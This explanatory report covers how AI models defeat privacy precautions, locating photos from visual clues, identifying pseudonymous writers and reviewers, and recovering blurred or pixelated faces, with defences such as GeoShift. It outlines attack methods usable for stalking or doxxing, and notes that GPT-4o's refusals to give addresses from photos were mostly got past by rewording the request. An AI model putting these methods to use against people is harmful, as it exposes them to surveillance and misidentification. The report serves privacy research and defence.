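# How AI inference defeats privacy precautions: stripped metadata, blurring, redaction, pseudonyms and k-anonymity

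## How a privacy precaution can fail without a breach

A privacy precaution is a step to hide identity, location or another private fact before sharing something. People strip the coordinates from a photo, blur a face, black out a name in a document or write under a pseudonym. Institutions coarsen a dataset before releasing it, for example by replacing birth dates with ten-year age bands. The rest of the photo, document or dataset stays mostly unchanged, and machine-learning models can often infer the hidden fact from it. This can happen without a break-in, and the person affected may never learn of it.

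Photographs are the simplest case. A phone writes GPS coordinates into an image file. The owner can delete them before posting the picture, but it still shows the street's shopfronts, road markings and style of kerb. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) can work out the location from the picture alone. For Xataka On's *Some People Are Using OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini to Find the Location*, journalists gave such a model a simple screenshot, and it identified a specific street in Chicago. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model came within a mile of the right place for 60% of 50 photos.

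The owner in this story deleted the coordinates correctly, but that hides the place only if no viewer can recognise it from the picture. Every other precaution also depends on an assumption about what an observer can do. Blurring a face protects a person as long as viewers need the face to know who it is. A pseudonym works as long as nobody compares the account with whatever else its owner has written, and a coarsened dataset works as long as nobody has a second dataset to compare it with. Observers get better at making these inferences over time, so a precaution that worked when a photo was posted can fail later even though the photo hasn't changed.

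The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new AI models by giving them about 1,000 words of unpublished writing and asking who the author was. The models generally gave flattering wrong answers. According to SFist (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus identified Piper from 125 words of an unpublished political column. A friend got the same result on a separate computer, so the model was probably not using Piper's account details. The models had become better at identifying the author, although Piper's style was no more distinctive than before.

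### Inference, leaks and bad redaction

Inference means working out a hidden fact from the information that remains, without access to the hidden data. It is easy to confuse with a breach because in both cases a stranger learns something private.

*9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) describes an example of a breach. A researcher found that outsiders could reach a database of 9 million images belonging to ClarityCheck, a service for looking people up. After a breach like this, a company can close the database, check its logs for visitors and write to the people in the pictures.

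Poor execution is a different kind of failure. For example, someone draws a black box over a name in a PDF but leaves the text underneath, and a reader copies it out. Whoever prepared the document can prevent this next time by deleting the hidden name.

Inference can defeat a privacy precaution even when security is good and the precaution is carried out carefully. For example, if a surgeon's name has been removed from a document that still describes the surgeon as head of the only transplant unit in a small country, a reader can work out who it is. There is no intrusion to log, because the reader is using material that its holder chose to share.

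Some cases fall between disclosure and inference. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who tells a chatbot about having terminal cancer and later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI system has some access to the chatbot's model or memory and recommends refusal, although nobody at the insurer ever sees the conversation. The paper presents this as inference without disclosure, and no record does change hands word for word. But the information came from what the person told the chatbot, whereas in a pure case of inference nobody ever told the system the fact.

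### Four causes

Four things let an observer get past a precaution: information left in the material, patterns a model has learned, outside information, and a drop in the effort required. Most real failures involve more than one.

The most familiar cause of failure is information left in the material. A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or account handle, names a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a postcode, birth date or job, does not name anyone alone but can do so in combination with others. Precautions tend to remove direct identifiers and keep quasi-identifiers, because those make the material worth sharing. But a few quasi-identifiers can be enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

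In free text, the identifying details that remain are harder to list. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test on GeoText, a 2010 collection of tweets in which unique identifiers replace every handle. Six models, most of which had a search tool and used it on nearly every user, tried to work out where each of 1,697 users lived from a week of posts. At least one model reliably came within a kilometre for 135 of them. Of those, 95 had mentioned a dormitory, a named venue, a street or a similar detail. Another 17 had mentioned no such detail, and the models located them by dialect, slang, local radio, transit lines and sports teams. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to lucky guesses. The attack therefore failed for most users at that range, though the best models' median error was only about 20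 km. The models could locate nobody when Anthropic gave them the pseudonyms alone, so memory of the dataset does not explain the result.

An editor removing identifying details would not think to cut a mention of a radio station. *VeilLens* (2026), a system that checks images before people share them, is motivated by the same problem in pictures, where models can infer private details from context that users think is safe.

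A model can recognise things that the material does not state by drawing on its parametric knowledge, which is what it has retained from training and can use without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or their authorship. With no web access and no list of suspects, the model named the right reviewer 55% of the time. This was possible only because many of those reviewers had published a lot of other writing under their own names. For authors about whom another Claude model, Opus 5.5, reported no knowledge at all, Fable 5.2's success rate was below 2%.

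Auxiliary information is outside data that an attacker combines with the protected material. In a well-known attack from the 2000s, researchers used it to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it works on text too. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used AI agents to compare partly redacted interviews with scientists against published papers, and recovered 6 identities from the 24 interviews attacked. The scientists' descriptions of their projects looked harmless in the transcripts, but they could reveal who was speaking when matched to a paper on the same project that listed its authors. A data holder controls what it releases, but not what else is public now or later.

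A privacy precaution can fail because attacks become cheaper and faster. People overlook this cause most easily because it adds nothing to what a determined investigator could already do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own attacks on pseudonymous accounts. Its large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text) exploit clues that a skilled investigator would also spot, but they cost only $1 to $4 per profile in its experiments. Anthropic reports a similar gap in speed in a simulated task of linking accounts across social media. A human analyst would need roughly two and a half hours just to read a median case of about 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

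Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, tested the same thing on consenting volunteers. Their agent answered intrusive questions about family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. It also wrote dossiers, and the volunteers guessed that theirs would have taken a person a median of 30 hours. One dossier included a home address that the volunteer did not think was recorded anywhere on the internet, but a family email domain encoded the street and house number. All four causes contributed. The clue was in the domain name, a model that knows how people abbreviate street names could read it, other public sources tied it to a person, and the search was cheap enough to be worth making.

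### Practical obscurity

Most people who post under a pseudonym rely on nobody bothering to identify them. This protection, called practical obscurity, comes from the effort it takes to find and combine facts rather than from the facts being secret.

In 1979 journalists sued under the US Freedom of Information Act for FBI files on the Medico brothers. The bureau released files on the brothers who had died but refused to release the rap sheet (a compiled criminal record) of Charles, who was still alive. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in its account of the case that anyone could in principle have gathered the entries from police blotters and arrest records, but the Court held that the information was still "practically obscure". The U.S. Department of Justice's guidance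 on the ruling quotes the Court's view that there is a strong privacy interest in "compiled computerized information".

The EU's Court of Justice reached a related result in 2014, when it told Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about one man's debt from its search results. Paleka and colleagues connect both rulings to the mosaic theory in US law, under which long-term tracking of a person's movements can count as a search even though each movement was in plain view.

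The value that the judges recognised in these rulings is the same when AI does the inference, but their remedies may not work because they relied on a gatekeeper who could withhold information or be ordered to restrict access to it. The FBI held the rap sheet, and Google ran the index. An AI agent can assemble the compilation on request from scattered public pages, so there may be no finished file for a court to keep closed.

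Obscurity of this kind also weakens over time, even if the material doesn't change. The tweets in GeoText date from 2010 and the ICML reviews from 2020. The people who wrote them may have judged the risk sensibly for those years, but the models that located or identified them came out in 2026. Anyone who kept a copy can try again whenever a better model appears, and each attempt costs less than the last. Taking the original down doesn't help much once a model has learned from it because, as Desai and colleagues note, deleting one's online writing does not remove it from existing models.

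The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), partly allows for this kind of failure. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* says that a data holder may ignore purely theoretical chances of identification and should consider what is reasonably likely, starting with a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone. The law firm Taylor Wessing, summarising the guidance, lists cost, time and future technology among the factors to weigh, and says that holders should watch for newly public datasets that make re-identification (linking protected material back to a particular person) easier. A dataset that passed this test in 2020 could therefore fail it in 2026 with every row unchanged. The regular reviews that the ICO recommends would catch that. They work well for data that the holder still controls, but can do little about a file that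 thousands of people have already downloaded.

### How often the attacker is right

Claims about these attacks are hard to interpret without both recall and precision. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attack identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the attack's identifications that are correct. The two can differ because an attack can decline to guess.

Lermen and colleagues ran an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing the direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent named 226 of them correctly, named 25 wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. It correctly identified 67% of the users (recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (precision). An attacker who requires more confidence before naming anyone will lower recall and usually raise precision.

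Every one of those 338 people had a real identity for the agent to find. An attacker in the world often cannot count on that. Someone hunting for the author of an anonymous post among a company's employees may be searching a candidate pool, the set of people among whom the attacker looks for a match, that does not contain the author at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool, r the recall, and f the rate at which the attack names somebody for a target who has no match. Assume for simplicity that the attack never names the wrong person for a target who does have one. Then:

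precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If π = 0.5, an attack with r = 0.6 and f = 0.03 on 1,000 targets correctly names 300 of the 500 who have a match and wrongly names 15 of the 500 who do not, so its precision is about 95%. If π = 0.05, only 50 targets have a match, and the attack correctly names 30 of them. It also wrongly names about 28 or 29 of the other 950, so its precision falls to about 51%. Precision falls even though r and f are unchanged, because far more targets have no match and any name the attack gives them is wrong.

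The simplifying assumption overstates the attacker's precision, mostly when matches are common. Lermen and colleagues give the full formula, which also counts wrong guesses on targets who do have a match. Their Hacker News agent made such errors on 25 of 338 targets, or 7.4%. At that rate, precision in the example drops from 95% to about 85% when π = 0.5, but only from 51% to about 48% when π = 0.05, because nearly all the errors in that case come from targets with no match.

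A careful attacker can respond by abstaining much more. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attacks keep at least 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 has a match. That estimate deserves some suspicion because it must rest on seeing no wrong guesses among the 5,000 targets without a match that they used to measure f. A single wrong guess would have cut precision at that π to about 4%, and a true rate of one in 10,000 would be easy to miss in a sample of that size.

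At a precision of 51%, about half of the people named had nothing to do with the post. An employer who receives a name and a list of matching details sees much the same thing whether the match is right or wrong. The people wrongly named had no precaution that failed, since the post was never theirs. To clear themselves, they would have to show that they didn't write it, and they can't start until someone tells them they are under suspicion.

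## Photographs with the location data removed

Phones and cameras store a photo's GPS coordinates as metadata in a format called EXIF, which can also record the date and time. Stripping the metadata deletes all of this.

Platforms often remove the metadata themselves. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Mission* that Facebook and Instagram remove metadata from uploaded photos but keep it in separate databases. Other users can't read the coordinates, but the platform can, and so could anyone who broke into its databases. A photo emailed as a file may keep its metadata unless the sender removes it.

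Stripping is still worth doing, because a stranger who has the coordinates doesn't need to infer anything.

### From clues to coordinates

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called GeoTrace that works in stages. A general vision-language model first lists the clues in a photo, such as text on signs, road markings, building styles, plants, terrain and the position of the sun, without guessing the place. The model then picks the most likely country, followed by the state, city, neighbourhood and street, searching the web to check each guess against the clues. Finally, it checks that its answers agree with one another and gives a vaguer location if the evidence is weak.

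In one example, the photo showed a shopping street from above. The model identified a Sephora, a Blue Nile, a faint sign for a third business, red kerbs and modern streetlights. The architecture and road markings pointed to the United States, and the combination of shops suggested Texas. Sephora has many branches, so its sign alone would not have identified the location, but all three businesses had branches in one Austin development, and the layout matched. The model also named the apartment building the photo was taken from.

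Small objects matter most for locating a photo precisely. When GeoTrace placed a photo within 1 km, the model had used signs in 69% of cases and small pieces of street infrastructure in 66%. For photos that it placed only roughly, it relied mostly on the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). *Doxing via the Lens* found a similar mix in three other models, which also used licence plate patterns and waste bins, a detail few people would think to check for before posting a photo.

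How an attacker organises these steps affects the result. GPT-5 mini placed 7.6% of Shi and colleagues' photos within 1 km of where they were taken when asked only for the location, 11.0% when it could also search the web, and 17.0% with GeoTrace.

Other systems put more effort into checking. GeoPAVE, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, proposes up to three locations and then looks for evidence about each one, such as the script on a sign, the elevation or the nearby businesses. It rejects any location that the evidence seriously contradicts. On 2,524 photos from places where people had checked in on Foursquare, it located 16.9% to within 500 m, compared with 14.9% for the same Gemini model alone. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its strategy according to how difficult a photo looks and can run a reverse image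 search, which finds similar pictures online. It improved on ordinary models by about 7% at country level and 5% at finer levels, and it halved the number of "unknown" answers. Checking helped in these tests, but most of the ability came from the underlying model.

### Specialised models and general ones

Before general models could do this, researchers trained models specifically for geolocation. Some search a large database for the most similar picture and copy its location. Others divide the world into cells and learn to assign each photo to one. These models used to lead the standard benchmarks, so the serious threat seemed to come from specialist tools.

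*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks had overstated the accuracy of specialised geolocation models. In four of the five benchmarks audited, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from accounts whose other photos were in the specialised models' training data or search database, so a model could do well by recognising the photographer's camera and habits. When the researchers removed those accounts and tested the models again on a set of street-view images, the best specialised model's accuracy at naming the country fell from 74% to 47%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which use no such database, stayed at 66% and 58% and ranked first and second.

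An attacker therefore no longer needs special software, since a general model that anyone can use does at least as well on photos from a stranger's account. The shortcut of matching a photo to others by the same person is also a privacy problem. For 568 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, the search method's best match was another picture by the same person, and it placed 78% of those photos within 1 km of where they were taken. The figure fell to 5% when the researchers made it use the best match from somebody else. Removing the location data from a new photo may do little for someone whose older photos are still public with their coordinates attached.

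### City-level and street-level accuracy

Researchers usually score a guess by its distance from the true location. Most count a guess within 25 km as city-level and one within 1 km as street-level, although *VeilLens* uses 10 km for city-level. The term "street-level" overstates the precision, because a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres and can hold thousands of homes. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres.

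A scammer only needs to know the city where a photo was taken. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *准确率87%-91%，AI可通过图片视觉线索识别拍照地点* (2026) that AI recognised the location of 87% to 91% of travel photos in a test by the security company McAfee. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* (2026), which appears to cover the same test, specifies that the models named the city and country. McAfee, which sells protection against scams, warned that a criminal could send a fake bank alert about a payment in the town where the victim is on holiday.

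A stalker who knows only that a photo was taken in a city of a million people has little to go on, but one who has narrowed it to a few streets can look for the building. Stalkers were finding people from photos before current AI models existed. In 2019, a stalker in Japan found a singer by studying the reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

The 2025 results are already outdated, but they provide a baseline. Liu and colleagues called the accuracy of general models "often low" in absolute terms. Their improved system, trained on 30,000 photos and tested on 20,000 others, placed 28.7% of the test photos within 1 km of where they were taken.

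*Doxing via the Lens* used photos closer to those a stalker would care about. The researchers took 500 iPhone photos in California, staging more than 100 scenes, and sorted most of them into three levels of risk. Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home, Level 2 shows a home or its immediate surroundings without such a person, and Level 3 shows both. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the limit in California's privacy law. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were precise for 19.7% of photos and GPT-5's for 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for 268 non-experts. Homes were harder to locate than public spaces, with accuracy falling by about 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2 and by about 3 more at Level 3.

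OpenAI's o3 came within a mile of the true location for 60% of a smaller set of photographs, but its median error on the full collection was 5.5 km (about 3.4 miles).

GPT-4o's refusals to answer gave little protection. With three guesses, it gave a usable address for only about 14% of the photos. When the researchers changed how they asked, it gave one for 94% of the photos it had left unanswered, although most of those addresses were imprecise.

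Investigators at the open-source research group Bellingcat ran a smaller test on their own holiday photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* republishes the second round, from August 2025, which scored the models from 0 to 10 on 20 photos. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high, and the more powerful versions of GPT-5 placed a Dutch beach in France. With so few photos, the ranking is weak evidence, but it shows that a newer model isn't always better at locating photos.

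Results for 2026 models vary more with the photos than with the model:

| Test | Photos | Model or system | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Worldwide | GPT-4o | 20.7% | 42.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Worldwide | GeoSpy, a commercial tool | 25.0% | 53.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | 525 ordinary outdoor photos | Gemini 3 Flash with GeoTrace | 25.7% | 58.5% |
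| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 4,536 Flickr photos | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 41.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 4,536 Flickr photos | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.2% | 29.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 5,000 street-view images | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0% | 15.7% |

The tests in this table used different photos, so their scores alone don't show whether models improved over the year. GeoCLIP, a specialised model from 2023, was included in two of the tests, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 12.1% within 1 km in Liu and colleagues' test and 9.6% on Jiang and colleagues' Flickr photos, so the Flickr photos were probably harder. GPT-4o scored 1.7 times as high as GeoCLIP, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.5 times as high.

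Even the 7.0% for street-view images overstates how often Gemini inferred the location, because a camera had printed the coordinates on 274 of the 5,000 images, where a model could read them. If Gemini got all of those right, it placed only about 1.6% of the others within 1 km.

City centres are at the opposite extreme. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models on 109 sites in dense, walkable parts of 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks. It split the sites by how often the models could locate them without help. At the 44 easier sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash named a place within 1 km of the site 91.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 85.4% of the time. At the 65 harder sites, the rates were 47.2% and 34.0%. Sorting the sites by the models' own success somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two groups. Anyone who posts a photo from a busy city street should assume that a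 current model can probably locate it.

Whether models locate photos better than people depends on which people they are compared with. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, against 996 km for the human reference. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with world championship finalists in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street view comes from. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, and the better finalist in each round averaged 4,770, which correspond to misses of about 207 km and 70 km. The players had only a minute per round, but they could use a map and the models couldn't. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), written for Bellingcat, tested Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photos. It found big improvements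 but concluded that humans remain key.

Wrong answers can be as dangerous as right ones, because they can lead someone to the home of uninvolved people, and models are poor at recognising them. When Zhang and Wang told the models a true but imprecise location, such as a landmark 2 km away, the typical answer at the harder sites was as far from the truth as the hint. A stalker who enters a rough idea of the area may therefore get it back as a finding. The researchers also asked the models whether a photo came from within 150 metres of a claimed place. No model could reliably tell the right place from one just outside that limit, and 84% of the false confirmations came with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

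### Police, companies and investigators

GeoSpy, the commercial tool in the table, is now called Raven. *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* (Cox, 2026) reports that it can now find the exact house where someone took a photo. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office use it, and even a picture of a washing machine can be enough.

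The published tests are little help in judging such a tool. Liu and colleagues removed indoor scenes from their dataset, and Shi and colleagues used only outdoor photos, so neither measured how often a system finds the right house from a picture of a room. That accuracy matters a great deal when a police search might follow. Given the reports, it is still unsafe to assume that an indoor photo is anonymous just because no street is visible.

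Geolocation also has legitimate uses. Investigative journalists need to know whether a video shows the town named in its caption, and a model can suggest places to check. Bellingcat's trials treat the models as a source of leads for a person to verify. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, which reports on research with three universities, accepts that the technology may help journalism and robotics. It also finds that most people don't know that general models can infer locations without GPS data. The risks it lists include covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them).

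A journalist has to confirm a location before publishing it, but a stalker can visit several possible locations. In *Doxing via the Lens*, allowing GPT-5 three guesses raised its share of precise locations from 17.4% to 22.0%.

Privacy International adds that platforms might make money from inferred locations. Even a platform that had permanently deleted the coordinates could then recover some of them from the pictures.

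### What can replace stripping

Removing visible clues such as street signs gives only partial protection. Shi and colleagues had a model find the revealing details in each photo and paint over them. Success at locating photos to street level fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, but city-level success fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%, because the plants, climate and architecture were still visible. *Doxing via the Lens* likewise found that blurring the obvious clues left others for the model to use. Heavier cropping may not be enough either. When Mao and colleagues cut every view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. The models in that test could look around and move through the scene, so the results overstate how well a model would do with a single cropped photo.

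Removing the whole background should work much better, since almost every clue above is there. It leaves the person's face, which is a separate problem, and any reflections. *Doxing via the Lens* tested models on photos of reflections in car bodies and glass, imitating the Japanese stalking case. They precisely located only 3.5% of these photos, the lowest rate for any category. Removing the background also makes the photo useless for showing friends a view.

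A more ambitious defence replaces the clues with false ones. Shi and colleagues' system, GeoShift, chooses another place with a similar climate and landscape and edits a few details in the photo to match it. In one photo of a ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, replaced the American flag with an Australian one and altered other text to point to Sydney. GeoShift cut Gemini 3 Flash's success at locating photos from 25.7% to 3.8% at street level and from 58.5% to 12.0% at city level. It worked much better than removing the clues because the evidence left in the photos supported a wrong answer.

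The defence has several limitations. When the attacker had three guesses, street-level success rose again to 9.0%. In 65% of the cases where the defence failed, the attacking model detected conflicting clues and rejected the false ones. The tool also sends the photo to a commercial image editor, so the user must trust another company with the original. A version that planned its edits on the user's own computer still used that editor and was weaker, leaving street-level success at 9.3%. The edited photo is also falsified, which may be acceptable for a holiday picture but not for a journalist's evidence.

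Adversarial perturbation makes small changes to an image's pixels that cause a model to misread the image or decline to answer. In *Doxing via the Lens*, this reduced usable answers but also made it harder for models to read text and answer ordinary questions about the picture. The researchers considered it fragile. Shi and colleagues explain that it is a poor long-term precaution because a perturbation designed for one model may not work on another, and an attacker can try several models or wait for a newer one. A human investigator would still see the same scene.

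The McAfee test came with advice to post holiday photos only after getting home. This works well against being tracked down during the trip, because a stranger who identifies the hotel learns only where the person was last week. Unlike with the other defences here, this doesn't depend on how good the model is. But it doesn't protect places a person keeps returning to, since a photo of someone's front door is as useful to a stalker a month later as on the day it was taken.

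Several photos together are also more revealing than one. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes how a delivery screenshot, a favourite snack shop and a station on the way home can together narrow down where someone lives, although each looks harmless. Accuracy figures for single photos therefore understate the risk to a regular poster. If a model places a quarter of someone's neighbourhood photos correctly, ten photos will give two or three correct answers on average. Those answers will tend to agree, while the wrong ones may be scattered.

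Editing photos one at a time can help an attacker who has several photos of the same place. If GeoShift made one picture of a street look like Sydney and the next like Lisbon, an attacker could tell from the contradiction which clues to ignore. Shi and colleagues propose giving all photos of a place the same false location, but they haven't tested this. The owner would also have to edit or remove any earlier photos of the place.

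## Blurred, pixelated and covered faces

Removing the background from a photo still leaves the face, which people usually blur, pixelate or cover with a solid box. Each method stops a casual viewer from recognising the person, but they leave very different amounts of information in the file.

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a black-and-white photo, each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). For example, four neighbouring pixels in a row on a face might have brightnesses of 40, 200, 80 and 120, and the pixels at either end of the row, which stay visible, might both have a brightness of 100.

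Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. In a small example, each pixel gets half its own value plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours' values, so a pixel of 40 between pixels of 100 and 200 becomes 20 + 25 + 50 = 95. Pixelation, also called mosaicing, divides the face into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value. A solid box sets every pixel it covers to one fixed colour.

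| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Gaussian blur | 95 | 130 | 120 | 105 |
| Pixelation, blocks of two | 120 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Solid box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blurred row looks nothing like the original, but only one set of four original values could have produced it, so the blur has spread the information out without destroying it. The pixelated row contains only two distinct numbers. The first block could have been 40 and 200, 200 and 40, or 120 and 120, and there is no way to tell which from the row alone. The box gives the same row for every face.

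### Matching without restoring

An attacker with a list of people who might be in the picture may not need the original pixels. They only need to work out which of those people would look like this after pixelation. In the example, the published blocks are 120 and 100. Suppose another photo of one candidate, in slightly brighter light, gives blocks of 130 and 110, and a photo of a second candidate gives 70 and 200. The first candidate is clearly the better match, although the attacker still doesn't know the four original values.

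In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov automated this kind of recognition. They collected clear photos of known people, obscured them in the same way as the target image, and trained a neural network to name the person in each obscured copy. They didn't have to specify which leftover patterns the network should use. They then tested it on obscured photos that weren't in its training data.

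Their larger test used 530 celebrities, so a random guess would be right 0.19% of the time. They pixelated each face in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which left a grid of 14 by 14 blocks. The network's top guess was right for 57.6% of the photos, and the right name was among its top five for 72.2%. The same type of network was right for 75.5% of the clear photos, so pixelation lowered its accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

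The researchers also put photos of 40 people through YouTube's face-blurring tool, which the company had promoted as a way to share protest footage without exposing the activists. They couldn't identify any of the blurred faces by eye. The network correctly identified 57.75% of them, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

The test conditions behind these figures favoured the attacker. Everyone in the test photos was on the list, and the network always had to pick a name from it, so precision would fall sharply in a search for somebody who might not be on the list. The attacker also had more than 100 labelled photos of each celebrity. A social network may well have that many for its users, and the paper gives the operator of a photo service as its example, but most people trying to identify a stranger do not. However, this was a simple network from 2016, and the researchers expected a more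 sophisticated one to do better.

Pixelation protects a face better when it leaves fewer blocks, so block size in pixels means little by itself. On the smaller photos of the 40 people, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels left a grid of only about 6 by 7, and the network still identified the right person 96% of the time, as often as from clear photos. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's AI research lab, tested coarser grids on photos of house numbers. A network trained on obscured digits read 55% of them correctly when each digit had 4 by 4 blocks, 24% with 2 by 2, and 20% when the whole digit was one flat colour, which was close to chance. Neither study tested faces on grids that coarse.

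Pixelation is weaker in video. As a person moves, the blocks cover different parts of the face, so each frame contains new pixel averages. According to McPherson and colleagues, Cavedon and colleagues used these changes to rebuild pixelated footage until people could identify the objects in it.

### Working backwards from the blur

Mahloujifar and colleagues also attacked blur directly, by searching for an image that gives the same result when blurred. Their program starts from random noise, blurs it with the same code that blurred the target, and measures the difference between the two blurred images. It then adjusts the unblurred image's pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process 5,000 times. If only one original could have produced the blurred version, the search should end up close to it.

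This assumes the attacker has the exact blurring code, including how it rounds numbers and treats the edges of the image, and knows which region it covered and how it blended that region into the rest. The researchers chose these conditions to measure the worst case. They are plausible for public datasets, since some come with the code that obscured them, but a person looking at one blurred photo in a newspaper would usually have to guess all these details.

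The researchers showed some restored faces as illustrations but didn't measure how often the attack identifies people, because that would have meant identifying real ones. They tested whether software could read digits and licence plates instead. The results for house numbers were:

| Method | Digits read before reversal | Digits read after reversal | Digits recognised by a network trained on obscured examples |
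|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, smaller radius | 57% | 84% | 84% |
| Gaussian blur, larger radius | 30% | 55% | 72% |
| Pixelation, 4 by 4 blocks | 26% | 26% | 55% |
| Pixelation, 4 by 4 blocks, plus random noise | 21% | 26% | 49% |
| Pixelation, one block | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Reversal gave no improvement against pixelation because the search stops at the first image that pixelates to the right blocks, and the pixelated image already does. That doesn't make 4 by 4 pixelation safe, as the recognition column shows. The study's fourth method, a solid box, has no row because it leaves no facial detail to analyze.

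On licence plates, reversing the milder blur raised the share of characters read from 35% to 88%. Trying to reverse pixelation produced no gain, but the pixelation was much heavier than the blur. It reduced the entire plate to 16 blocks at most, too few for any method to recover a registration number, while even the strongest blur had a radius of only a fortieth of the plate's diagonal.

The paper also gives a mathematical account of the difference. Let P be the distribution of all possible photos of one person's face, over every angle and lighting condition, and Q the same for another person. A quantity called the Rényi divergence, D(P, Q), is zero when the two sets of photos are statistically identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If M is the method of obscuring, then:

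- for exact Gaussian blur, D(M(P), M(Q)) = D(P, Q)
- for pixelation, D(M(P), M(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q)
- for pixelation plus noise, D(M(P), M(Q)) ≤ αW²/σ²
- for a solid box, D(M(P), M(Q)) = 0

In the third line, σ is the strength of the noise, W measures how far apart the two people's photos were originally, and α is a setting of the divergence. Adding more noise therefore lowers the limit on how distinguishable the two people can be. Exact blur leaves them as distinguishable as before, at least to a computer.

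*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) had argued instead that a strong Gaussian blur effectively removes the details of a face, and pointed out that Google had blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major incident of someone undoing it. Rounding explains the disagreement. An exact blur weakens fine detail without removing it completely, but software rounds the results before saving them, which erases detail that has become faint enough.

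In the four-pixel example, software that rounded to the nearest ten would save the blurred row as 100, 130, 120 and 110. Working backwards from these gives 52, 196, 76 and 132 instead of 40, 200, 80 and 120. Rounding errors of up to 5 have grown into errors of up to 12, but the second pixel is still clearly the brightest. Real blurs spread each pixel over a much wider area, which makes the errors grow faster. That fits the results above, where the larger radius protected digits better than the smaller one but still failed for more than half of them.

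An attacker without the exact code can still undo some face anonymisation. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, built a system called Revelio, which uses what a generative model has memorised about faces to approximately reverse a blur. It restored even heavily blurred faces well enough to re-identify people. *Fantômas* (2022) tested whether 15 face anonymisation methods could be undone, using tools that included ordinary photo-restoration models, and found 11 of the methods at least partly reversible.

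Some obscured faces can be recovered without AI. Tech Policy Press's *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* recounts a case from nearly 20 years ago, as told by the image-forensics expert Hany Farid. A serious criminal had posted photos online with a spiral distortion over the face. Reversing the distortion in Photoshop, the program used to make it, revealed the criminal's identity and led to an arrest.

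### Clothes, build and surroundings

All of this concerns the pixels inside the obscured area. Mahloujifar and colleagues explicitly leave out everything else, and give the example of a football player whose face is covered but whose team uniform and shirt number are visible. Anyone with the team list can name the player, even if a solid box hides the face completely.

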